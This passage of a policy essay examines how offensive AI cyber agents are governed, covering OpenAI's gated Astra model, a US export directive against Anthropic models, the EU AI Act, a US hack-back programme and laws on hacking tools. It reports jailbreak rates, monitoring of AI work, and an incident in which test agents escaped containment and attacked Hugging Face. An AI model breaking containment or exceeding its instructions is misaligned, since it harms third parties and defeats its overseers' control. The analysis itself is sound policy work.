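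OpenAI still gave up time and computing power. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI added that it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry, so its willingness to accept delays is better evidence of good faith than the framework's wording. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what it paused, and no law obliged it to pause anything.

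### One model, two levels of access

Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered Astra widely but locked its most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend those abilities from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face a broader set of refusals than ordinary accounts.

This lets far more people use the model for ordinary work, but it also makes the public's safety depend on how well the model's restrictions hold. A criminal who wanted to use Mythos Preview had to get into one of the partner organisations or steal the model, whereas anyone with an account can try to jailbreak Astra. Jailbreaks work far less often on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 59 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

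Strict filters also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. If another program is calling the model, the task stops. A company that relied on Astra to check its network overnight could find in the morning that the check was unfinished.

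Astra's release would probably comply with a ban on "uncontrolled release", since OpenAI kept the means to limit who used the model and for what. Such a ban would in effect make access control compulsory, so supporters of a ban and supporters of access control are closer than they sometimes suggest. Without a ban, as now, a developer that drops its access controls breaks only its own policy.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

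The US government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. Its latest executive order on AI and security is Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Developers do not need a licence to release a model.

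Part of the executive order addresses the complaint that companies choose which defenders get access. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and wider access to AI defensive tools for state and local authorities. Many American water systems belong to local authorities, so these measures could help organisations that Glasswing missed, if the authorities also get people who can use the tools.

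The US government's later steps added little. Two executive orders of 29 September dealt with the government's use of the term "super intelligence" and with a website. On the same day, six companies signed an accord promising audits, outside evaluations and controls to stop their models from hacking. The accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

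The government was much stricter with Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were American. Its other models stayed available.

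Anthropic said, in a statement summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The directive's legal basis is hard to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government has not published the directive, and Anthropic's description mentions only "national security authorities". An American official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Those rules have long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which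 would explain the directive's reach. It is less clear that a foreigner who types questions into a model has received an export, because the model's parameters never leave the server. Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, so no precedent settled the point.

The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Csernatoni and Pawlak's paper, published six days later, still describes it as in force, but the error doesn't undermine their argument. They warn that "unilateral state authority" can abruptly change who has access to these models, whatever the developer has decided. They want the EU to invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

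Eighteen days is a long time for a security team that has built its work around a model. Attackers who used stolen or open-weight models were unaffected. A chief information security officer interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* advises companies to treat reliance on a handful of AI providers as a supply risk and to assume that attackers have capable models too. The officer considers open-weight models useful to both attackers and defenders. For a foreign defender, a weaker model that nobody can switch off may be worth keeping in reserve.

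But a government that could never cut off a dangerous model would have no way to enforce a red line either. The directive shows that Washington can cut one off almost overnight. Its weaknesses were that outsiders could not check the grounds for it and that it treated a hospital's security team the same as a foreign spy. A better procedure would publish at least the legal basis and let vetted defenders, including foreign ones, keep working while officials investigated.

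### What the EU requires

The EU has more binding rules than the United States, but they deal with offensive hacking indirectly. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance, and cyber offence is not among them. Ordinary laws against hacking already make it a crime in every member state to use an AI agent to break into a computer.

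The Act deals with the danger through its rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. It names cyber offence as one of four risks they must always consider, along with loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The cyber risk covers models that enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, whether by making attacks easier for beginners or by increasing the damage experts can do.

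A developer that follows the code has to:

- set out in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable;
- test the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting it on the market;
- protect the parameters against theft;
- report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

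The code suggests giving access in stages, for example to vetted users first, as one possible safeguard. This is effectively differential access, though the code doesn't use that term, and the developer may choose other safeguards. The developer also proposes its own limits for acceptable risk, much as OpenAI does in its framework.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. But the Act's duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including those that publish their model's parameters. A company that does not sign must show some other way of complying. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

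It is unclear how far the Act covers an accident before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still used only for research or development, although the Commission expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The rules can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they can't secure access for Europeans, because they can't oblige an American developer to sell a model there or the US government to allow the sale.

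The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If a contractor also sells the system to civilian customers, the Act covers the civilian use. A European defence ministry could therefore commission an offensive agent, and the company that built it would not have to explain the agent itself to the AI Office, as long as nobody used it for any other purpose.

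## The case for keeping offensive agents lawful

No rule made specifically for offensive agents stops a government from commissioning one for its own forces, and supporters of the fourth position want to keep it that way. Few of them want agents to run without limits, but they claim that existing law and ordinary government oversight are enough, and that banning the technology would do more harm than good. They cite competition with rival states, the needs of security testers, and the laws that already make hacking a crime. Supporters often combine these arguments, although they apply to different people. Competition with China might justify a secret offensive agent for the National Security Agency (NSA), but it doesn't justify letting a company that tests hospital networks use one.

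### Rivals will build them anyway

The strategic argument is that a state that gives up offensive agents will face rivals that have kept theirs. Theo Bearman of IAPS makes this argument in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* and calls the deliberate use of such agents inevitable. Besides the 2025 espionage campaign, he cites a month-long, Claude-assisted operation that took data from several Mexican government agencies. He also cites an attack on Taiwan's government, announced in August 2026, in which agents reportedly handled the work from reconnaissance to data theft.

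Agents would relieve a shortage of skilled people. Kraprayoon and Ee cite research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks, Russian cyberattacks became much cruder because the hackers had used up what they had prepared. Agents working in parallel could keep preparing new attacks. A small agent left on a foreign computer could also help spies by reading the files there and sending home only the valuable ones, with less risk of discovery than copying everything.

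The case from deterrence is weaker. A state that reveals a cyber weapon to threaten a rival also shows the rival what to patch. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, note that the Pentagon conceded in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities held in reserve deter little on their own. They think AI can change this, because the owner of an agent that constantly finds new flaws can reveal one and still threaten to use others. They also argue that AI is moving cyber operations out of the "gray zone" of hostile activity below the level of armed conflict, such as spying and brief disruption.

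The evidence from Bahrami and colleagues doesn't go that far. They rate recent Russian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns on speed, intensity and control, where control includes the ability to change an enemy's behaviour. None gets the top rating for control. Israel's operations against Iran come closest, but the researchers found no confirmed change in Iranian behaviour. Three of the six Israeli operations they list took place before the release of ChatGPT, so those three show what a skilled state can do without AI agents.

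A government doesn't need its own offensive agents to deter an attack by agents, because it can also retaliate with sanctions, human hackers or bombs. Gathering intelligence is the better reason to keep them, although most spying doesn't need agents that spread by themselves.

### Washington brings in private companies

The United States is already acting on the strategic argument. On 12 August 2026, Donald Trump signed a memorandum that opens government hacking operations to private companies. The law had previously barred companies from attacking the criminals who attacked them, according to the law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

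Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the programme works as follows:

1. An American company passes vetting and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require a bond of at least $1 million.
2. The company gathers reports of threats from other businesses and public agencies, and proposes an operation.
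3. Officials check that the target is a foreign criminal group and that the plan won't interfere with other agencies' work.
4. Two directors, one from each department, review the plan and approve it in writing.
5. The company carries out the operation under government supervision. If it discovers that the operation has gone beyond the approved limits, it must stop and report this.

Companies may secretly enter computer systems to collect information, and may disrupt or destroy systems and data. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum doesn't prohibit operations against infrastructure as such, and its definition of a disruptive operation covers industrial control systems.

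The public text doesn't mention AI, only "automation" as a way to streamline the programme, though there is also a classified annex. Bearman notes that the public text doesn't exclude agents, and he thinks the administration is probably open to using them. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that would allow their AI to be used on classified systems. Reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations.

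The memorandum's safeguards suit human hackers better than agents. An official approves an operation as a whole, so an agent could choose hundreds of steps that no official had seen. The company must stop once it discovers a problem, but by then an agent may have reached other people's networks. A $1 million bond is also tiny compared with the damage NotPetya caused.

Choosing targets is also risky, because the memorandum tells officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some states use criminals as proxies, and the connection is often hard to prove, so an American company could end up attacking a group that works for Russia or China. An agent that exceeded its instructions in such an operation could start a crisis between governments.

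In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, supports the basic arrangement, in which companies supply the skill and governments keep the authority. Within limits set by governments in advance, he would let companies immediately take limited, reversible measures on systems they control, such as suspending an agent that has gone wrong. Entering a system in another country would always need a government's authorisation. This division is sensible because speed is needed mostly for defence. A bank has to block an intruder in seconds, but it can usually wait for permission to attack the intruder's server.

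DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported in mid-October that the US government had not settled how to pay companies taking part in the programme or protect them legally. Three lawyers warned a week later that legal immunity might not cover these companies (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*). An intrusion that the US government has approved may still be a crime in the country where the targeted computer is.

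Critics also fear that other countries will copy the policy. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that 16 days after the memorandum, China made the first revision since 2010 to its law on mobilising civilian resources for national defence. The memorandum probably didn't cause the revision, since 16 days is very little time to prepare a law, but each government can now cite the other's policy to justify its own.

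### Testers need the attacker's tools

Security testers, whose job is to do what an attacker would do, also object that a ban on offensive tools would stop law-abiding people first.

Britain already has a way to allow realistic attacks within limits. Its National Cyber Security Centre has announced a scheme that matches infrastructure operators with accredited companies that simulate attacks on them, according to ITPro's *NCSC puts critical infrastructure to the test with new assessment scheme*. The tester and client agree beforehand which effects on the business to avoid. The tester must register every engagement in advance, and the client can stop it at any time. These rules govern permission and conduct, so they could apply to an AI agent as easily as to a person.

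Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), writing from inside the profession in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, are sceptical of regulation's record. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Researchers and software companies protested that this obstructed routine work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders. The United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues also point out that requiring human approval can prevent accidents but not crimes, because a criminal will approve the attack.

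They don't conclude that the old rules are good enough, however. Traditional tools are fairly predictable in what they do, what they can affect and who can use them. Agents are less predictable in all of these ways:

- Their behaviour varies from one run to the next, and it can change sharply when somebody replaces the model inside.
- They can affect systems that the toolmaker never had in mind.
- People with little training can use them.

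Older tools sometimes failed on one of these points, but the others limited the danger. For example, a network scanner could wreck delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people could get near enough to run one there. Happe and colleagues argue that nothing limits the danger in this way when a tool fails on all of them at once.

They therefore want researchers to have a person oversee any agent running outside a contained test network, and governments to require such oversight in regulated industries. They also want international rules that use narrow definitions, exempt research and are drafted with help from security specialists. They call it their community's responsibility to "drive regulation and governance". This is surprising given their doubts about regulation, but the two are compatible if the Wassenaar rule failed because it was badly drafted.

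Happe and colleagues make their most important concession on publication. They generally favour open-weight models, but they recommend that developers of models with offensive abilities keep the parameters private and check who their customers are. They also say that a research model able to sabotage critical infrastructure by itself should not be published openly. This position is close to the Global Call's proposed ban on uncontrolled release.

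Recent crime supports their caution. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using an AI penetration-testing tool since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. In some cases the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. On 1 December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named several such tools that attackers were using. A tester can fairly reply that criminals already have these tools, so taking them away from defenders would only make matters worse. That is a good reason not to ban tools that are already public, but it doesn't justify publishing a much more powerful one.

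### Hacking is already a crime

The legal argument is that breaking into a computer without permission is a crime whether the intruder types the commands or gives the job to an agent. The people behind the Mexican break-ins would be just as guilty if they had done all the work by hand. A new offence would add little, and lawyers would have to argue about how much autonomy makes a program an "agent".

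The American memorandum fits this view quite well, because it permits and limits a new kind of hacking without defining AI. A company needs government approval to enter a criminal group's computers, whatever software it uses, and the programme must comply with the existing federal hacking law.

This reasoning is strong for deliberate crimes. The main difficulty with foreign hackers is usually catching them, and a second criminal charge doesn't help with that or restrain a state that approves its own operations.

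The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test. Bearman notes that OpenAI never intended its agents to attack another company and had tried to contain them. Criminal law usually requires intent, so it isn't obvious that any person committed a crime.

One answer is to hold the operator responsible for what the agent foreseeably does. Happe and colleagues favour this for users, but they describe a case it doesn't settle. A toolmaker builds a testing agent with the best safeguards available, and somebody later installs a newer model that gets past them and does things the toolmaker never intended. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, it seems unfair to blame the toolmaker, even though the tool helped cause the harm.

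Under the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed responsibility, by contrast, everyone who contributed to a harmful outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. A law based on this theory would give victims somebody to claim against, but it might also punish a student who had published a small, apparently harmless piece of the agent.

Since July 2026, any laboratory that tests cyber agents has known that they may break out and attack strangers. The next laboratory to lose control of its agents will therefore find it harder to claim surprise, which might help a victim sue for negligence. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a developer racing its rivals may decide that the risk is worth taking.

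Existing criminal law seems adequate for people who use agents to commit crimes, but not for those who run them carelessly. A narrow duty to test an agent's containment and be able to stop every copy of it could fill this gap. Supporters of keeping offensive agents lawful could accept such a duty, since it would resemble the safety duties that already apply to other dangerous work.

### Protecting the targets instead

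Bahrami and colleagues prefer to concentrate on defence. They claim that governments cannot deal with the threat by "regulating offensive AI capabilities directly", because open-weight models capable of offensive tasks are already widely available and their users leave no record that officials could check.

Bahrami and colleagues explain the danger by comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose attackers disable ten systems a day and engineers restore six. The backlog grows by four a day and reaches 120 after 30 days. Each system might be repairable, but the damage as a whole becomes close to permanent. The paper gives no measured rates for any real sector, and it acknowledges that the idea needs testing against data.

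Their main proposal concerns open-source software, on which the US government relies heavily. Many of its maintainers are independent contributors who cannot meet the requirements for federal contracts. Under the proposal:

- CISA and the federal standards agency would back security standards that computers could check automatically;
- software would have to meet a minimum standard for federal use;
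- maintainers would earn money by checking patches written by AI and supplying proof that their software met the standard.

The government could later extend the system to industrial controls and local government networks. Bahrami and colleagues don't expect the market to do this on its own, partly because each company assumes somebody else will pay to secure free software.

The paper's abstract also calls for "a more aggressive posture in offensive testing", but its detailed proposals don't explain what that would involve. Daria Bahrami works for Dreadnode, as does a co-author who builds offensive agents there, so both have a commercial interest in such testing. The proposal for open-source software is still good. It would help against human criminals as well as agents, and supporters of every position could accept it.

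This is a weak argument against restrictions, though, because by the paper's reasoning, slowing attackers helps as much as speeding up repairs. If the ten attacks a day fell to six, the backlog would stop growing. Whether a restriction could slow attackers depends on how much weaker the freely available models are than the best ones, which Bahrami and colleagues don't examine.

### The safeguards supporters would accept

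Supporters of lawful use want the government to control its own agents. Bearman lists eight safeguards that he considers the minimum if the American programme uses AI. Officials would test each system on a realistic cyber range, certify it, and tell Congress about their decisions. Operators would need live monitoring, a way to shut the system down, and logs that nobody could alter. He also wants a narrower list of targets, tougher penalties for companies that break the rules, and stricter reporting of operations that go beyond their limits. He calls this a "precautionary approach for now", which he would relax if the technology for controlling agents improves.

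The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 makes the bureau's use of AI agents subject to human review and legal controls, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. The strategy also provides for courts to authorise the tools the bureau uses to spy on or disrupt computers remotely.

With safeguards like these, the fourth position is closer to a ban on certain uses than it first appears. Kraprayoon and Ee doubt that a blanket prohibition would work, but they also want states to promise not to use agents against nuclear command systems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who makes the rules. A government can change its own safeguards when they become inconvenient, and a rival has no way to check that it follows them. The American memorandum gave officials until 11 October to write the programme's operating procedures. Parts of those procedures must follow the classified annex, so outsiders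 may never learn whether the procedures include any of Bearman's safeguards.

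## Whether offensive capability can be separated from defensive

Bearman wrote his safeguards for openly offensive agents. Most agents with hacking skills are harder to classify, because a bank's security testers and a ransomware gang both want software that can break into the bank. Whether offensive capability can be separated from defensive depends on the stage of the intrusion. Security people often say that attack and defence are one skill used with different intentions, which is nearly true of finding flaws but mostly false of causing damage.

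| Stage | What a defender needs | What only an attacker needs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | To search software that the defender writes or relies on | To keep the flaw secret from those who could fix it | Nearly complete |
| Proving it exploitable | Enough evidence to rule out a false alarm and judge the danger | An attack that works reliably on strangers' machines | Large |
| Gaining access | To learn whether a way in exists, with the owner's consent | Entry without consent | Nearly complete in technique |
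| Moving through a network | To learn how far an intruder could get within an agreed area | Spread into networks that nobody has agreed to test | Large inside the agreed area, small outside it |
| Staying hidden | To check whether the alarms work | To stay for years, destroy logs and survive removal | Partial |
| Causing damage | To rehearse recovery, usually on copies | Real destruction | Small |

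### Finding flaws and fixing them

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested how well AI systems can find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The seven finalist teams' systems had about 143 hours to search 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent of those planted and about 80 per cent of those found). Some sources give lower percentages because DARPA originally gave the total as 70. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

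In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the competition's figure of about $152 a task is the cost of each successful submission, which could be a patch, proof of a flaw or a correct verdict on a bug report. The total cost was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that the systems fixed. Some of that money paid for several teams to do the same work, and some went on real flaws that nobody had planted. The systems found 18 of these real flaws and patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C.

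Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested simpler tools on the planted flaws. An ordinary fuzzer, which bombards a program with altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 without a language model. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, so AI probably had more to add there. They also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent not designed for security work, running on a model from early 2025. Given an input that triggered the flaw, it wrote correct patches for 33 of the 63. Two people checked the patches by hand, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

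Each tool had one isolated task under laboratory conditions, but the results suggest that much of the defensive skill is general programming skill, and the offensive skill probably is too. A developer would struggle to remove either from a coding model without making it worse at coding.

By 2026, AI was finding real software flaws in large numbers. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 fixes in a single release. Anthropic withheld the same model from the public because of its hacking ability, which makes it a clear example of one ability serving both attack and defence.

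Owners of commercial software have had one natural advantage at this stage, because they had the source code while attackers had only the finished program. Owners of open-source software never had this advantage, since their code is public. Happe and colleagues point out that language models can now turn finished programs back into something close to source code, so the advantage is shrinking.

Fixing flaws is the only skill in this stage that is specific to defenders. Even a fix helps attackers a little, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

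### How much proof a defender needs

One way to separate offensive from defensive capability would be to let AI search for flaws but not exploit them. However, a reported flaw is of little use until somebody has checked it, and AI systems report many flaws that don't exist.

According to Happe and colleagues, the share of valid security reports sent to cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, fell from about 15 per cent to 5 per cent in 2025, as people sent in flaws that language models had invented. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending several hours a day checking good ones.

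XBOW, a company that sells an AI penetration tester, requires its agent to prove the flaws it finds. In 2025 the agent reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions. By publication, the companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303, but 208 submissions were duplicates and 209 were classed as informative. XBOW claims that the companies confirmed every submission as a real problem, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown.

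NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a much lower count of 285 flaws. It quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, telling an audience not to trust a language model that reports a vulnerability. He prefers to have a conventional program test whether the attack works. A law that forbade such tests would leave defenders with the false alarms.

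A defender can prove that a flaw exists without building a working exploit. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had required systems to build exploits against their opponents. The newer competition dropped that requirement and still produced dozens of patches. Three of the seven teams tried to patch flaws they had not managed to trigger, and three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without any such proof.

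A defender can often stop at a crash or a harmless demonstration. A few specialists have a reason to go further, because a crash doesn't always show how serious a flaw is and some vendors ignore a report until they see the flaw exploited. An attack that works every time on hardened machines is mainly useful to attackers. These are different products, but a model good enough to produce the crash or demonstration will often be able to produce the reliable attack too.

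### Inside a live network

Testing a whole organisation requires more offensive skill than fixing code, because the client wants to know whether somebody could get in. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional agreed to spend at least ten hours on the task, and the researchers counted the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS.

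The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall. Nine of its 11 reports were valid (82 per cent), while the winner, a person, made 13 reports, all valid. Only 55 per cent of the weaker version's reports were valid. Agents in general struggled with graphical programs. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

The scoring favoured attackers' skills, giving participants full marks for exploiting a flaw and fewer for only confirming that the conditions for it existed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary penetration tests concentrate on easier flaws. Still, all ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave administrator or system-level access, and clients pay testers to find such flaws.

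Up to this point, a security tester and an attacker do the same work, but they differ in where they stop. The university allowed participants into 12 sections of its network, and Lin and colleagues report that no agent went outside them. This is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that agents respect boundaries by themselves, because a researcher watched the agents at all times and could end a session, and university staff monitored the network.

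### Staying hidden, and how criminals got Cobalt Strike

Stealth is useful to defenders as well as criminals. A company that wants to know whether its intrusion detection system would notice a careful attacker needs testers who try to avoid detection.

Cobalt Strike, which appeared in 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who has already broken in. The security company Recorded Future (2021) used it to imitate three groups of attackers and check its own detection rules. It also observed that Cobalt Strike's developers kept making the program harder to detect. Raphael Mudge's more recent evasion projects are likewise meant for people who build and evaluate detection products, according to Cobalt Strike's *Raphael Mudge*.

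Attackers liked the program for the same reasons. Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) reports that the security company first saw them use it in 2016. For the next two years or so, about two-thirds of the campaigns it identified came from spies or well-funded criminals. From 2019, Proofpoint could link only 15 per cent of campaigns to known groups, which suggests that the program had spread to a much wider range of attackers. Malicious use rose by 161 per cent from 2019 to 2020, and a cracked copy of a new version began to circulate in March 2020.

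The seller required buyers to prove who they were, but that didn't help much once criminals could steal an old copy or buy one on a hacking forum. Criminals also got the official training guides and videos, which taught users how to run an intrusion. Britain's National Crime Agency says these materials made the program easy to use for people with little skill or money.

In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool, against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80 per cent of its computer system, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware that came with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

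Defenders eventually had some success against criminal use of Cobalt Strike. In March 2023, an American court allowed Microsoft, the tool's owner Fortra, and a health-sector group to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control cracked copies. In June 2024, police forces and companies flagged 690 such installations in 27 countries and got 593 taken down. Fortra later claimed that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). Fortra has an interest in reporting a large drop, and criminals may have switched to other tools.

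The history suggests that vetting buyers works poorly when the software runs on the buyer's own machine. It is weaker evidence about hosted AI models, which a criminal can't copy just by becoming a customer. Open-weight models are a closer parallel, but their developers don't vet anyone.

A few kinds of stealth are specific to attackers. A penetration tester's work has an end date, after which the client wants everything removed, whereas spies like those behind Volt Typhoon want to stay in a network for years. Testers also have little reason to destroy a client's logs, since the client will want to use them to see what its alarms missed.

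The ability to do damage is even easier to separate from defensive work. A tester who reaches the file server can leave a harmless note to prove it, and an operator who wants to rehearse a ransomware attack can encrypt copies of files. Malware researchers sometimes need to study destructive programs, but they can do so in an isolated laboratory. The main legitimate customers for an agent that destroys live systems are governments, which want it for offence.

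### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

Legislators have tried for about twenty years to separate good hacking tools from bad ones by looking at what a tool does, why somebody made it, whether the target's owner consented, and what damage followed.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 export control on "intrusion software" defines the term by technical function. The software must be designed or altered to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and must also take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control covers systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The drafters were thinking of companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

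In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published draft rules that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The department would normally have refused applications for products that included zero-day exploits. Researchers pointed out that telling a foreign vendor how to reproduce a flaw in its own product might count as exporting technology. A multinational company might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign staff. After hundreds of critical comments, the department dropped the draft.

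The members of the arrangement added exemptions in 2017 for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, and the United States adopted the narrower control in rules that took effect in 2022. Prosecutors have enforced the control against some of its intended targets. In 2023, German prosecutors charged former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher over unlicensed exports to Turkey. But the control exempts software that is freely available to the public, and it relies on exporters to apply for licences. Ransomware gangs with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike ignore the export controls that legitimate buyers have to follow.

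German law distinguishes offensive programs from defensive ones by their purpose. Since 2007, section 202c of the criminal code has punished anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. Security workers feared that the law would cover their ordinary tools, and some developers took theirs offline or moved them abroad.

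A security company's manager, a lecturer and a private user challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court turned down their complaints in 2009 because it read the law narrowly. Under its reading, the law covers a program only if its maker designed or altered it for crime, not if it is merely suitable for crime. That purpose must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or advertising. A tester who obtains genuine malware for an authorised test does not break the law either, because the tester is not preparing a crime. This reading protects testers well and makes it hard to prosecute the maker of anything that has a plausible second use.

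Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, covers people who make or supply a tool intending it for computer crime, and those who supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The second part is a problem for honest vendors, because anyone who publishes a popular testing tool must expect some misuse. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels and has widespread lawful uses. They have successfully used the law against the young man behind Titanium Stresser, a supposed stress-testing service that customers used for more than 1.7 million attacks on websites and other online services.

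The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no general offence of making a hacking tool. Prosecutors can still charge a developer with helping customers commit crimes. The American developer of NanoCore, a remote-access program, was sentenced to almost three years in prison in 2018 after he admitted selling it to people he knew would use it for crime.

American hacking law relies mainly on whether the owner allowed access, so it covers most hacking without banning any tools. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But permission can be ambiguous. In 2019, Iowa's court administration asked two security testers to break into a courthouse. Police arrested them because local officials disputed the state's right to authorise the break-in, and prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Permission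 can also be misused. In 2021, the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for money had not broken the hacking law, because he was entitled to use that database.

A law can also be based on an act's effect. Since 2015, section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act has provided for up to 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases, for unauthorised acts that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it. The accused must know the act was unauthorised and intend the damage or be reckless about it. Someone whose agent strays into a stranger's network might therefore escape conviction. A test of effect also leaves out most espionage, and the effect may depend on how the victim responds, as it did at Colonial Pipeline.

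### One agent that does both jobs

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that takes a list of addresses, looks for flaws, breaks in, and writes a report. One customer points it at its own network, and another at a hospital abroad.

| Test | Customer testing its own network | Customer attacking the hospital | What an official would have to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical function | May need an export licence | The same | The software |
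| Purpose | Lawful | The customer is guilty, but the maker probably isn't | What the maker and customer intended |
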